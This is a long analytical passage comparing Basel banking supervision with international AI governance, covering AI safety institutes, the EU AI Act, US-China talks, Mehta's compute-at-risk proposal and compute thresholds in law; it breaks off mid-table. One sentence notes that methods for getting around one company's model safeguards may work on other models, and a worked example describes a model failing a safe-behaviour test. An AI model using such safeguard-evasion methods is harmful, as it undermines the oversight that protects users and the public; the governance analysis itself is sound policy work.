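The programme probably had most of its effect before the Committee published the grades. Assessors tell the authorities what they have found, and changes the authorities make before the assessment closes count towards the result. Singapore, Switzerland, China and Brazil all corrected their rules during their 2013 assessments and were graded compliant. By the end of 2016 the Committee had assessed every member, and only the EU had an overall grade below largely compliant.

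The EU faced few consequences for its poor grade, because the Committee cannot fine a member or suspend its banks' access to anything, and a member with a poor grade keeps its seat and its say in decisions. The EU extended the discount for small firms to larger loans in 2019, and its 2024 regulation kept both the discount and the derivatives exemption. In the American case, the Committee changed the standard itself. Its new securitisation rules, published in the same month as the grades, included a formula close to the one American regulators already used, and the 2017 package contains an alternative set of weights for countries that don't allow ratings. So the members that corrected themselves were mostly those that wanted to reassure foreign investors and supervisors, while the two largest markets kept the exceptions that mattered to them or had the standard adjusted. Peer review works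 well for correcting oversights and for members that want a good grade, but it has a poor record of removing deliberate exceptions that have strong domestic support.

### Why members comply at all

Reputation partly explains why members adopt the rules. A head of supervision meets the same colleagues three times a year and will need their cooperation in the next crisis, so does not want to have to explain a bad grade to them. But the delays to the trading-book rules suggest that embarrassment puts little pressure on members when several are late together, since each can point to the others.

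Investors put more pressure on banks than on governments. After 2010, many European banks published what their ratios would be under the full Basel III rules, years before those rules had been phased in, because analysts asked for the figure. But investors can apply this pressure only when they have comparable figures, and few can work out how much of a reported ratio comes from a generous national definition.

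Host countries can apply stronger pressure by refusing entry to foreign banks. In July 1991 regulators in several countries closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). BCCI had split its structure between Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands to avoid having a single supervisor for the whole group, and it had secretly acquired control of American banks. Congress responded with the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act of 1991. Under the Act, a foreign bank could open a branch in the United States only if the Federal Reserve found that authorities in its home country supervised it comprehensively on a consolidated basis, meaning across its entire worldwide business. The Committee had recommended this kind of supervision in its 1983 paper on foreign establishments, and the Act made it a condition of entry to the US market.

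This affected China's banks, none of which opened a new American branch under the Act until the Federal Reserve approved an application from China Merchants Bank in November 2007. By then Congress had relaxed the test a little, and the Federal Reserve found only that the Chinese authorities were actively working towards consolidated supervision. In May 2012, when it ruled on an application from Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, it found for the first time that they had achieved it. China had joined the Committee between the two decisions. Another American law, passed in 1999, offers wider powers to foreign banks that are well capitalised. Under its rules, the Federal Reserve judges this partly by whether the bank's home country has adopted capital standards consistent with Basel.

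A weakness of this lever is that it works best for the countries with the largest markets. In 1987 the United States and Britain could threaten to apply their own ratio to foreign banks. In 2025, when the United States was behind on adoption, the other members waited, and none seriously threatened to keep American banks out.

The IMF and the World Bank provide another check through joint reviews of countries' financial systems, which began in 1999. In 2010 the IMF made the part on stability compulsory for 25 jurisdictions with the most important financial sectors. Many of the reviews grade supervision against the Committee's *Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision*, first issued in 1997. Under the principles, requirements for internationally active banks should be no lower than the Basel standards, but a country without such banks can get good grades while using an older accord.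 Governments that need IMF loans have more reason to act on the reviewers' advice.

### Why other countries copied the standards

Most countries that adopted the 1988 ratio had no part in writing it and had no large internationally active banks. Adopting a finished standard costs a small supervisor less than writing its own. The standard also comes with training and gives the supervisor a reason to refuse bankers who want special treatment. Foreign banks with local subsidiaries also prefer to use one set of calculations. The EU lets its banks apply lower risk weights to some claims on foreign banks and governments if the European Commission has found their country's supervision equivalent to the EU's own. Banks and governments in those countries can therefore borrow more cheaply from European banks.

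The most detailed evidence on poorer countries is in *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), a volume edited by the political scientist Emily Jones that compares ten countries and one regional union in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Politicians who wanted to attract foreign investors tended to favour the newer standards, and so did regulators with close ties to colleagues abroad. Rwanda, which hoped to become a regional financial centre, adopted them eagerly although its banks were small and simple. Ethiopia, whose government directed credit through state banks and kept foreign ones out, largely ignored them. The volume also describes a few cases of what specialists call mock compliance, where a country adopts the rules on paper but does little to enforce them.

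A long list of adopters is therefore weaker evidence of enforcement than it seems. Some of those countries adopted the standard as a signal, which is valuable even when the rule has little effect. Foreign supervisors and investors who rely on the list also have to look at how each country enforces the standard.

### Slaughter and Verdier on regulator networks

Anne-Marie Slaughter, a scholar of international law, made the best-known case for regulator networks in *A New World Order* (2004), and the Basel Committee was among her main examples. She argued that states face problems that cross borders, but nobody wants a world government to solve them. In her view, networks can help because the officials who meet are also the ones who regulate at home. They can act faster than diplomats, they understand the subject, and they can revise their agreements without a new treaty. Over time they learn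 to trust one another and care about their standing in the group, which gives them a reason to keep their word. Networks also spread good practice to countries with weaker institutions.

Pierre-Hugues Verdier replied in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), published in the *Yale Journal of International Law*, that Slaughter overstates how independent officials are of their own governments. He argued that regulators answer to legislators and ministers at home, and to the industries they regulate, and will defend those interests in a network as diplomats would in a treaty conference. In his account, networks work well when every member gains from using the same rule and none gains by leaving it, as with a common format for reporting data. They work badly when members disagree about who should bear the burden, or when each wants the others to keep a rule that it breaks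 itself.

A small example shows why networks struggle to prevent cheating. Suppose two countries each gain 3 if both apply a strict capital rule and 2 if neither does. If only one relaxes the rule, it gains 4 because its banks take business from the other country, which gains only 1. Each country does better by relaxing the rule whatever the other does, so both end up with 2. A penalty of more than 1 for relaxing the rule would make the strict rule the better choice for both. Verdier argues that a network can't impose such a penalty itself and has to rely on a powerful member or the market to impose one.

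The record supports Slaughter's account of the part of the process that networks control. The Committee agreed the 2010 standard within a year of proposing it, with twice as many members as before. In March 2020 its overseers postponed the 2017 package about two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, faster than any treaty conference could have acted. The corrections that members made during peer review also look like the learning she described.

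Verdier's account fits the later stages better. He wrote before the peer reviews began, and their results were much as he would have predicted. Members met the standard on most points and departed from it where home builders, small firms or users of derivatives stood to lose, or where a legislature had limited what regulators could do. The trading-book rules stalled in the line of business where banks lose clients soonest to foreign competitors with lower requirements.

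The temptation to cheat doesn't fully explain how members behaved. Most adopted the standards fully enough to earn the top grade, and the EU wrote an output floor into law without waiting for the United States, even though many of its banks opposed it. The EU and Britain also said they would apply the trading-book rules once others did. If they meant it, each preferred a common strict rule to a lax one and feared only being early, which is a milder problem than cheating. A firm American date might then have been enough to bring them in. But neither had to prove it while the United States had no rule, so we can't tell from the delays alone whether a member was waiting for others or would rather not comply.

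On balance, Verdier's argument is more convincing for rules that limit what a country's leading firms may do. Slaughter is right that a network can write such a rule and revise it quickly. But countries adhered to the Basel rules most closely where one or two large markets made access depend on compliance, and adherence weakened when the largest market was itself slow to adopt them.

### The objection that networks escape legislatures

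Critics of both kinds of network theory worry instead that unelected officials agree on a text abroad, then bring it home as an international commitment that parliament can hardly reopen. Japan's finance ministry used the 1988 standard in this way. Unlike depositors and taxpayers, banks have the staff to follow a technical negotiation for five years.

Michael Barr, then a law professor, and Geoffrey Miller answered the objection in 2006, in *Global Administrative Law: The View from Basel*. They pointed out that the Committee published drafts of Basel II and changed them in response to comments, and that each country then followed its own public procedure before anything became law. In the United States, Congress held hearings and the agencies changed their plans. Barr and Miller concluded that the process was more open than critics claimed.

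The history of the 2017 package bears them out. As vice chair, Barr proposed a rule that went beyond the standard, and the national procedure he had praised stopped it. Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* (2026) reported that its replacement could release billions of dollars for lending, dividends and share buybacks. In Europe, elected legislators wrote exceptions into the law and kept them after the Committee had graded them poorly. A Basel standard doesn't bind a government that objects to it, so other members can't count on it, because any national procedure that can reject a standard can also delay or weaken it.

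The worry about access is harder to dismiss, and it applies to national rulemaking as well as to Basel. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, has sued the Federal Reserve and Bowman, alleging that she met the heads of large Wall Street banks in secret to shape the new capital rules. In November 2026 the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case as premature because the rules were still pending, according to *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (Perera, 2026). The allegation is unproven, but Better Markets at least has an agency to sue and a final rule to challenge when it comes. Neither exists for a text that officials settle among themselves in Basel.

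## AI regulators today and proposals for a Basel-style committee

When the Basel Committee first met in 1975, its members could already inspect the books of banks in their own countries, and some could close a bank, as the West German supervisor had closed Herstatt. A Basel-style committee for AI would start with less power, because most of the public bodies that know how to examine advanced models need the developer's permission to do so.

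### The network of AI institutes

Nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was the network's first chair. Their institutes were mostly new, and the members agreed to cooperate on research, testing methods and guidance.

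Joint testing has been the network's most practical work. Before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts missing from a supplied text. They found that seemingly small differences in method could change the results. A second exercise tested models in ten languages, and a third, in 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

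In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as coordinator. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) calls the network one of the "most tangible policy innovations" of the AI summits that governments have held since 2023. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, wants to link it with the UN's scientific panel on AI so that more countries help to decide what to measure. The network can't write rules for developers, though, and its members have not promised to put its findings into national law, which is the kind of promise the Basel Committee's influence depends on.

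### Who can give a developer orders

The EU's AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has the widest powers. The EU's AI Act has imposed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, evaluate models, and order a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

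Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since 2023, but no law requires developers to cooperate. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* describes CAISI as the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models. Pranav Mehta's paper *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes AI rules modelled on Basel III, notes that neither CAISI nor the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control agency, has a mandate to make AI companies report incidents.

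| Body | Access to models | Power to give orders | In the institutes' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand it | Yes, with fines | Yes, through the Commission |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | No | Yes |
| CAISI (United States) | By agreement | No | Yes |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Requires an assessment before public launch | Yes | No |

Some other laws are less strict with developers. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000). A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

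The Bureau of Industry and Security has one important power, which is control over exports of advanced chips. In mid-November 2026 its parent, the Commerce Department, further restricted China's access to these chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Few developers can train a very large model without such chips, so this power resembles the leverage that New York and London had over foreign banks in 1987. But export controls restrict foreign developers, not the American companies that train many of the largest models.

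A limit on compute growth would have to apply before or during training, when regulators' existing powers are weakest. The EU's law imposes some duties while a model is in development, but it applies mainly to models that reach the market. Mehta points out that tools a company builds only for its own use remain largely outside formal regulation. A company could therefore train a very large model, use it only for its own research and avoid most of the rules.

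### What China has

China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, regularly gives developers orders. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithms before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The rules exempt organisations that develop such systems without offering them to the public in China, so they also leave training itself mostly unregulated.

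The nearest Chinese equivalent to a safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition that universities and research institutes formed in February 2025. It has no regulatory powers. China was not a founding member of the institutes' network, and there is no sign that it has joined since.

The Basel Committee could manage without China until 2009 because Chinese banks were not a serious competitive threat to American or Japanese banks in 1988. A network of AI regulators would need to include China sooner. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports President Trump's view that the United States leads in AI, China is second and no other country is close. If Trump is even roughly right, a growth factor adopted without China would not cover the competitor that American developers worry about most.

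### Government positions in late 2026

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel between them for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The next exchange was due by the end of that month, but neither government seems to have published an account of one.

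Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. The Basel Committee's first agreement was also informal, but it was written down and specified what each supervisor should check.

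Trump's remarks on regulation are mixed. He told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. After the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though he would oppose rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He may mean that he would accept rules that cost companies little and that Washington and Beijing agree on between themselves. A binding limit on compute growth would be expensive, since investors value AI companies largely on expected growth. In September Trump had also said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

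The administration also objects to new institutions. Stan (2026) reported on 1 September, in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, that Washington would press G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. At home it relies on companies' promises. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety, which Trump called morally binding. The companies have since promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. An independent committee, due to meet by 31 January 2027, will oversee the teams and judge whether the companies are keeping to the accord. These measures may improve the companies' internal controls, but none of the reported commitments limits the size of a training run.

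Britain takes a different view. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that he wanted countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four proposed safeguards:

- Humans should stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene.
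- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts should assess how well companies manage those risks.
- AI should benefit the public, for example through science and medicine.

The AI Security Institute is due to propose international technical standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey has also called for more international cooperation on testing new models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

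*«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, enikos.gr's Greek account of reporting by Politico, says Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown achieved after the 2008 crisis, when Britain last chaired the G20 and rich countries agreed to strengthen financial regulation. Burnham would need American and Chinese approval. He will probably avoid any major step in Miami and begin with private talks, and few people know what form the compact would take.

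The precedent offers Burnham limited encouragement because he has no committee like the one the G20 used in 2009, which was 34 years old and whose members had the legal powers to act on the G20's demands. He also plans to reverse the order followed in 1987, when Britain and the United States settled a rule for their own banks first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. It will therefore enter the talks with no British rule that other countries' developers would have to meet.

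### Calls to control the pace

Some AI company leaders are willing to go further than their governments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower, coordinated progress in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In November he published a second part with principles for legislation, which IBTimes UK reports include independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of frontier development. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* is part of the same debate. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA.

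Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body with a mechanism for a coordinated slowdown. This is closer to a compute growth factor than the British compact is, because a single institution would both set standards and be able to influence the speed of development. But somebody would have to decide when to start the slowdown, possibly when the leading company had the most to lose from it. Banking has a similar problem with the countercyclical buffer, which the Federal Reserve has never activated. A growth factor would apply every year unless regulators changed it, so a limit would remain in place if they did nothing.

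The companies' support is useful, but they have their own interest in a limit. Like the banks that wanted a common capital rule in 1987, an AI company that fears being overtaken gains from a limit that also binds its competitors. A limit could also protect the companies already in the lead, depending on how regulators applied it to newcomers.

### Mehta's design

None of these proposals specifies how a Basel-style rule for AI would work. Mehta's July 2026 paper is the fullest attempt to do so. Its title refers to "macro-prudential" regulation, which deals with risks that build up across a whole industry rather than in one firm. Mehta argues that current AI safety policies mostly apply to single models or release decisions. A method for getting around one company's safeguards may also work on other companies' models before any company has reacted.

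The proposal covers the models that developers use internally, which are often more capable than those they sell. One part is a system for company staff, outside testers and researchers to report dangerous findings to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to a working group with a plan already prepared for that type of threat, such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, or model theft. The other part adapts six features of bank regulation.

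| Feature of bank regulation | Mehta's counterpart for AI | What exists already, according to Mehta |
|---|---|---|
| Capital based on risk-weighted assets | More testing, audits and restrictions for riskier models | Nothing equivalent |
| Stricter rules for the most important banks | A special category for the most important AI companies | The EU's systemic-risk category is closest |
| Countercyclical buffer | Rules that tighten when capabilities advance quickly | Nothing equivalent |
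| Public disclosure | Compulsory reports on compute, safety tests and incidents | Some EU duties and voluntary company reports |
| "Living wills" for closing a failed bank | Plans for emergency shutdown and retirement of models | Partly, in early company policies |
| Technical experts at central banks | A government unit with machine-learning experts | The British and American institutes and the EU AI Office |

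Mehta loosely describes all six as Basel III mechanisms. Living wills come from American law and from the Financial Stability Board, another international body, and technical expertise is a condition for supervision, not a Basel requirement. The Basel Committee's record therefore offers no evidence on how well living wills work, though this doesn't weaken the design.

### Compute-at-risk, step by step

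Mehta needs a counterpart to risk-weighted assets, a single figure that determines how strict the requirements should be. The formula is:

compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute, usually its training compute adjusted for improvements in method. A is its autonomy, from 0 for none to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect if it went wrong, and is 1 for the most widely deployed model.

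The paper's appendix applies this to a hypothetical model that about 400 researchers use at one company. The model has broad access to tools and can work on long tasks, but it is not allowed to deploy code on its own. It also writes to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products, which extends its reach. Because the company has disclosed only part of the model's tool access, the assessor gives a range for autonomy as well as for reach. The requirements depend on the top of each range.

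| | Best estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Autonomy | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Reach | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Compute-at-risk | 3.15 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |

In the example, the strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵, and the model reaches it only on the cautious estimate. Mehta concludes that partial disclosure put the model in that tier, and that secrecy therefore puts a company at a disadvantage. The principle is good, but the example supports it less clearly. If the company disclosed everything about tool access and the autonomy score settled at 0.70, the cautious estimate would still be 5.25 × 10²⁵, just above the boundary. The model stays in the strictest tier because its reach is uncertain. If reach were known to be 0.15, the estimate would be only 3.8 × 10²⁵, even with autonomy at 0.85.

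Models in the strictest tier need at least 1,000 hours of expert testing, weighted by the testers' independence and their access to the model.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

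The model falls short on testing and scores 0.62 on a test of whether it behaves safely under pressure, below the minimum of 0.75. The company must therefore isolate it from most of the network, suspend its access to the pipeline until an independent audit, add no users or tools, and submit it to independent evaluation.

The weights favour independent testers less than they appear to. The company is 412 weighted hours short, and its own staff could make up the shortfall in 1,373 unweighted hours, or about three and a half weeks for a team of ten. Mehta presents all the weights and thresholds as illustrations, so a pilot scheme could change them, for instance by requiring a minimum share of outside testing.

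The scheme makes large models more expensive to use but doesn't restrict C, the compute used to train them. A company could train a model with ten times the compute and keep its compute-at-risk the same by reducing its reach from 0.15 to 0.015, unless Mehta's proposed minimum reach score for highly capable models applied.

### The surge index

Mehta's counterpart to the credit-to-GDP gap is the Capability Surge Index, which measures how quickly total compute-at-risk has been rising across the most important AI companies. Two faster signals supplement it. One is whether models have crossed danger thresholds declared in advance, and the other is how quickly scores are improving on standard tests of agents. The government coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could still set the requirements by judgement, as bank supervisors do with the buffer. Mehta expects rules that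 relax in calm periods to survive changes of government better than rules that only tighten.

A calm period would be hard to define because Mehta's index, unlike the credit gap, is a rate of change, and the paper gives no normal rate to compare it with. The requirements might never relax if the coordinator treated the recent fivefold annual growth in training compute as a surge, but if it treated that growth as the trend, they could relax while models continued to grow at that pace.

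The formula also scores each system's autonomy relative to the most autonomous system, which always scores 1. The main part of the index would therefore miss an increase in autonomy across the whole industry, which is the kind of build-up it is meant to detect. For example, if two companies' systems scored 1.0 and 0.7 and both became twice as autonomous, their scores wouldn't change. Mehta regards the moving scale as an advantage, and the two faster signals might detect some of the change, but a fixed scale would detect more.

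### Where the analogy breaks, according to Mehta

Mehta is frank about the limits of the comparison with banking:

- A bank's accounts have to balance, which gives auditors something to check, but there are no comparable accounts for an AI system's capabilities.
- Investors and lenders continually reassess a bank's risk, and no market does the same for the risk from an AI company's models.
- AI capabilities advance over weeks or quarters, while credit cycles last for years, so regulators have less time to decide.
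- A central bank can lend to banks in a crisis, but nobody has an equivalent remedy once a harmful AI system has spread.

The paper also considers a harsher objection, that the scheme could give false assurance by copying the ratios and tiers of bank regulation without the conditions that make them work. Mehta answers that the proposal borrows the function of Basel's rules rather than their exact form, and that pilot exercises would test the metrics. This plan is reasonable but is not yet evidence, since the paper contains no experiment and every number in its example is hypothetical.

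The lack of accounts would be a much smaller problem for a compute limit than for Mehta's design, because an inspector can recalculate compute from a developer's records. The limit would not require scoring autonomy and reach, but it would treat a sandboxed research model the same as a widely deployed agent. A compute limit would still face the other three difficulties.

Because banks exploited the freedom to estimate their own risks, Mehta proposes that AI companies publish their own scores next to scores from a standard table, much as the output floor compares banks' models with standard weights. Experience with regulators also leads Mehta to warn that governments may abuse their position. A coordinator that receives reports of dangerous capabilities could use them for surveillance or to punish companies that have fallen out of favour. Mehta would restrict what the coordinator may collect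 and make its mandate subject to periodic renewal by legislators.

Mehta's international proposal follows the Basel pattern. Each jurisdiction would have its own coordinator, with a shared reporting format and mutual recognition. Mehta thinks agreement among the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would do much to deter regulatory arbitrage. That is plausible, but the United States currently opposes new oversight bodies.

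### Other institutional models

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed stronger enforcement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would set minimum standards and certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies. Participating countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also withhold chips and other inputs from them. These trade restrictions would supply the penalty that Verdier found missing from regulator networks. They resemble the 1991 American law that made a foreign bank's market access depend on its supervision at home. The restrictions would be difficult to apply if the United States were uncertified, because other governments might find American software even harder to refuse than American banks.

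*AI 2040* would leave regulation to national governments and add mutual verification, so each country could check what the others' developers were doing. This would go further than the Basel Committee's peer review, which covers only written rules.

Finlay prefers the example of civil aviation. In 1944 governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, now a UN agency, which replaced many national rules with a common framework. Accident rates later fell sharply. Airlines had a strong commercial reason to accept common rules because they wanted to land in other countries. AI developers can sell their services abroad without such an agreement, so governments would have to create an incentive for them to accept one.

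An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, also discusses the Basel Committee but wrongly dates it to after the 2008 crisis. The Committee met for about 13 years before agreeing on its first capital ratio, but the wrong date makes it seem that a crisis can quickly produce a working committee.

Standards probably cannot delay AI at all, according to a case study posted on an internet forum. Experience in banking partly supports this, because banks mostly met higher capital requirements without shrinking. Developers might likewise meet an AI standard that only requires more testing by paying for the tests, and continue to build larger models. They could not satisfy a compute growth factor by spending more, so it would be more likely to slow development, but governments would find it much harder to agree on for the same reason.

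## Compute thresholds in law and proposals for a limit that rises each year

No government has capped the size of a training run, but laws in the EU, California and New York already impose duties on developers whose models exceed a threshold of training compute. Lawmakers there had to choose the number, define what counts towards it and decide who could change it, and they found it harder to provide for changes than to choose the number. Anyone drafting a limit on compute growth would have to make the same decisions.

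### The numbers already in law

| Law | Threshold | Duties above it | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states object |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish information about the model; the largest developers also publish a safety framework | The state legislature |
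| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | The largest developers publish a safety framework and report incidents | The state legislature |

A developer that carries out the duties may train a model a thousand times larger.

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the two weeks can begin before training does. Developers allocate their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run starts and to keep checking it if it is below the threshold. These advance estimates are a useful precedent for a compute limit.

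A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. It bears the burden of proof, has to comply in the meantime and cannot argue that its own safety measures have removed the risk. The standard rises as models improve. In 2023, when GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a developer whose model was just above the threshold would have had a weak case. Its case would be much stronger now, because Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 50 times the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if it is equally capable.

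The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that many. When such developers release a model, they must publish basic information about it, such as its intended uses. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. California's law therefore covers models that a company never sells, which the EU's law mostly does not.

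New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in early 2026 made it similar to the California law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of California's 15 days. The Act also creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks.

### Who may change the numbers

The figure of 10²⁶ comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above it and told the Commerce Secretary to update the criteria regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any update.

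In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a decision that supplements or amends a law without a new vote on the law. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 51* requires it to do so as technology develops. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either asks for more time. At fivefold annual growth, the largest training run more than doubles in six months, but adopting a delegated act is still much faster than passing a law.

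The Commission has not used this power. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would soon exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. In July, legislators amended the AI Act, postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI but not the duties on general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, 2026). In September, the text of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu still set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

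The Commission acted faster on a lower threshold, now 10²³ FLOP, which is set in its guidelines and not in the Act. The guidelines use it to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission opened a consultation in April 2025 and by 18 July had raised the figure it first proposed, because several of the models it had based that figure on were non-commercial research projects. The number was easy to change because the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

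California has twice come close to letting an agency revise its threshold. In 2024 the Legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, under which a state agency would have updated the definition of covered models every year by regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, but this power was removed to meet opponents' concerns (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

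California's Department of Technology must report by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether and how to update the definitions in the state's frontier AI law (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the law as designed to evolve, which overstates the report's effect because the legislature may ignore its recommendations. Still, the report is the nearest thing in current law to a yearly review of a compute threshold.

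An outdated threshold does limited harm because it only makes more developers file reports than lawmakers intended, whereas an outdated limit would stop training runs that regulators no longer had reason to prevent, or allow runs that they did have reason to prevent.

### How developers count

The Commission lets developers estimate training compute from their use of chips or from the model's size and training data. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR and Epoch AI give the same training compute figure for Llama 3.1 405B.

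The two methods can give very different totals when one of the inputs is a guess. In one of the Commission's examples, an unnamed model with 1 billion parameters took 370,000 chip-hours. The Commission assumed that the chips ran at 50% of peak speed and calculated 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the other method, that total would imply about 110 trillion tokens of training data, three times the largest amount in any of its other examples. Probably either the chips ran far below 50% of peak speed or the hours included work other than training.

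Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which compute to count. After the main training run, a developer normally adjusts the model by training it on smaller sets of examples (fine-tuning) and by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success (reinforcement learning). The developer may also use training data written by other AI models (synthetic data) or train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs (distillation).

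| Computing used for | EU guidelines | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| The main training run | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's later fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts under the general rule, though the counting annex does not name it | Counts |
| Writing synthetic data that stays private, including discarded data | Counts | Not specified |
| Writing synthetic data that is public | Does not count | Not specified |
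| Training the parent model in distillation | Does not count | Not specified |
| Training separate models that score the main model's answers | Does not count | Not specified |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Does not count | Not specified |

The EU's general rule is that a developer should count all the computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, including everything that changes its parameters. Operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so switching to lower-precision arithmetic doesn't reduce the total. The Commission accepts an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%.

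To see how much the details matter, suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. An older model with 500 billion parameters generated 4 trillion tokens of private synthetic data, and the developer kept the best 1 trillion. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes six.

| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
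| Main run | 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.2 × 10¹³ | 7.2 × 10²⁴ |
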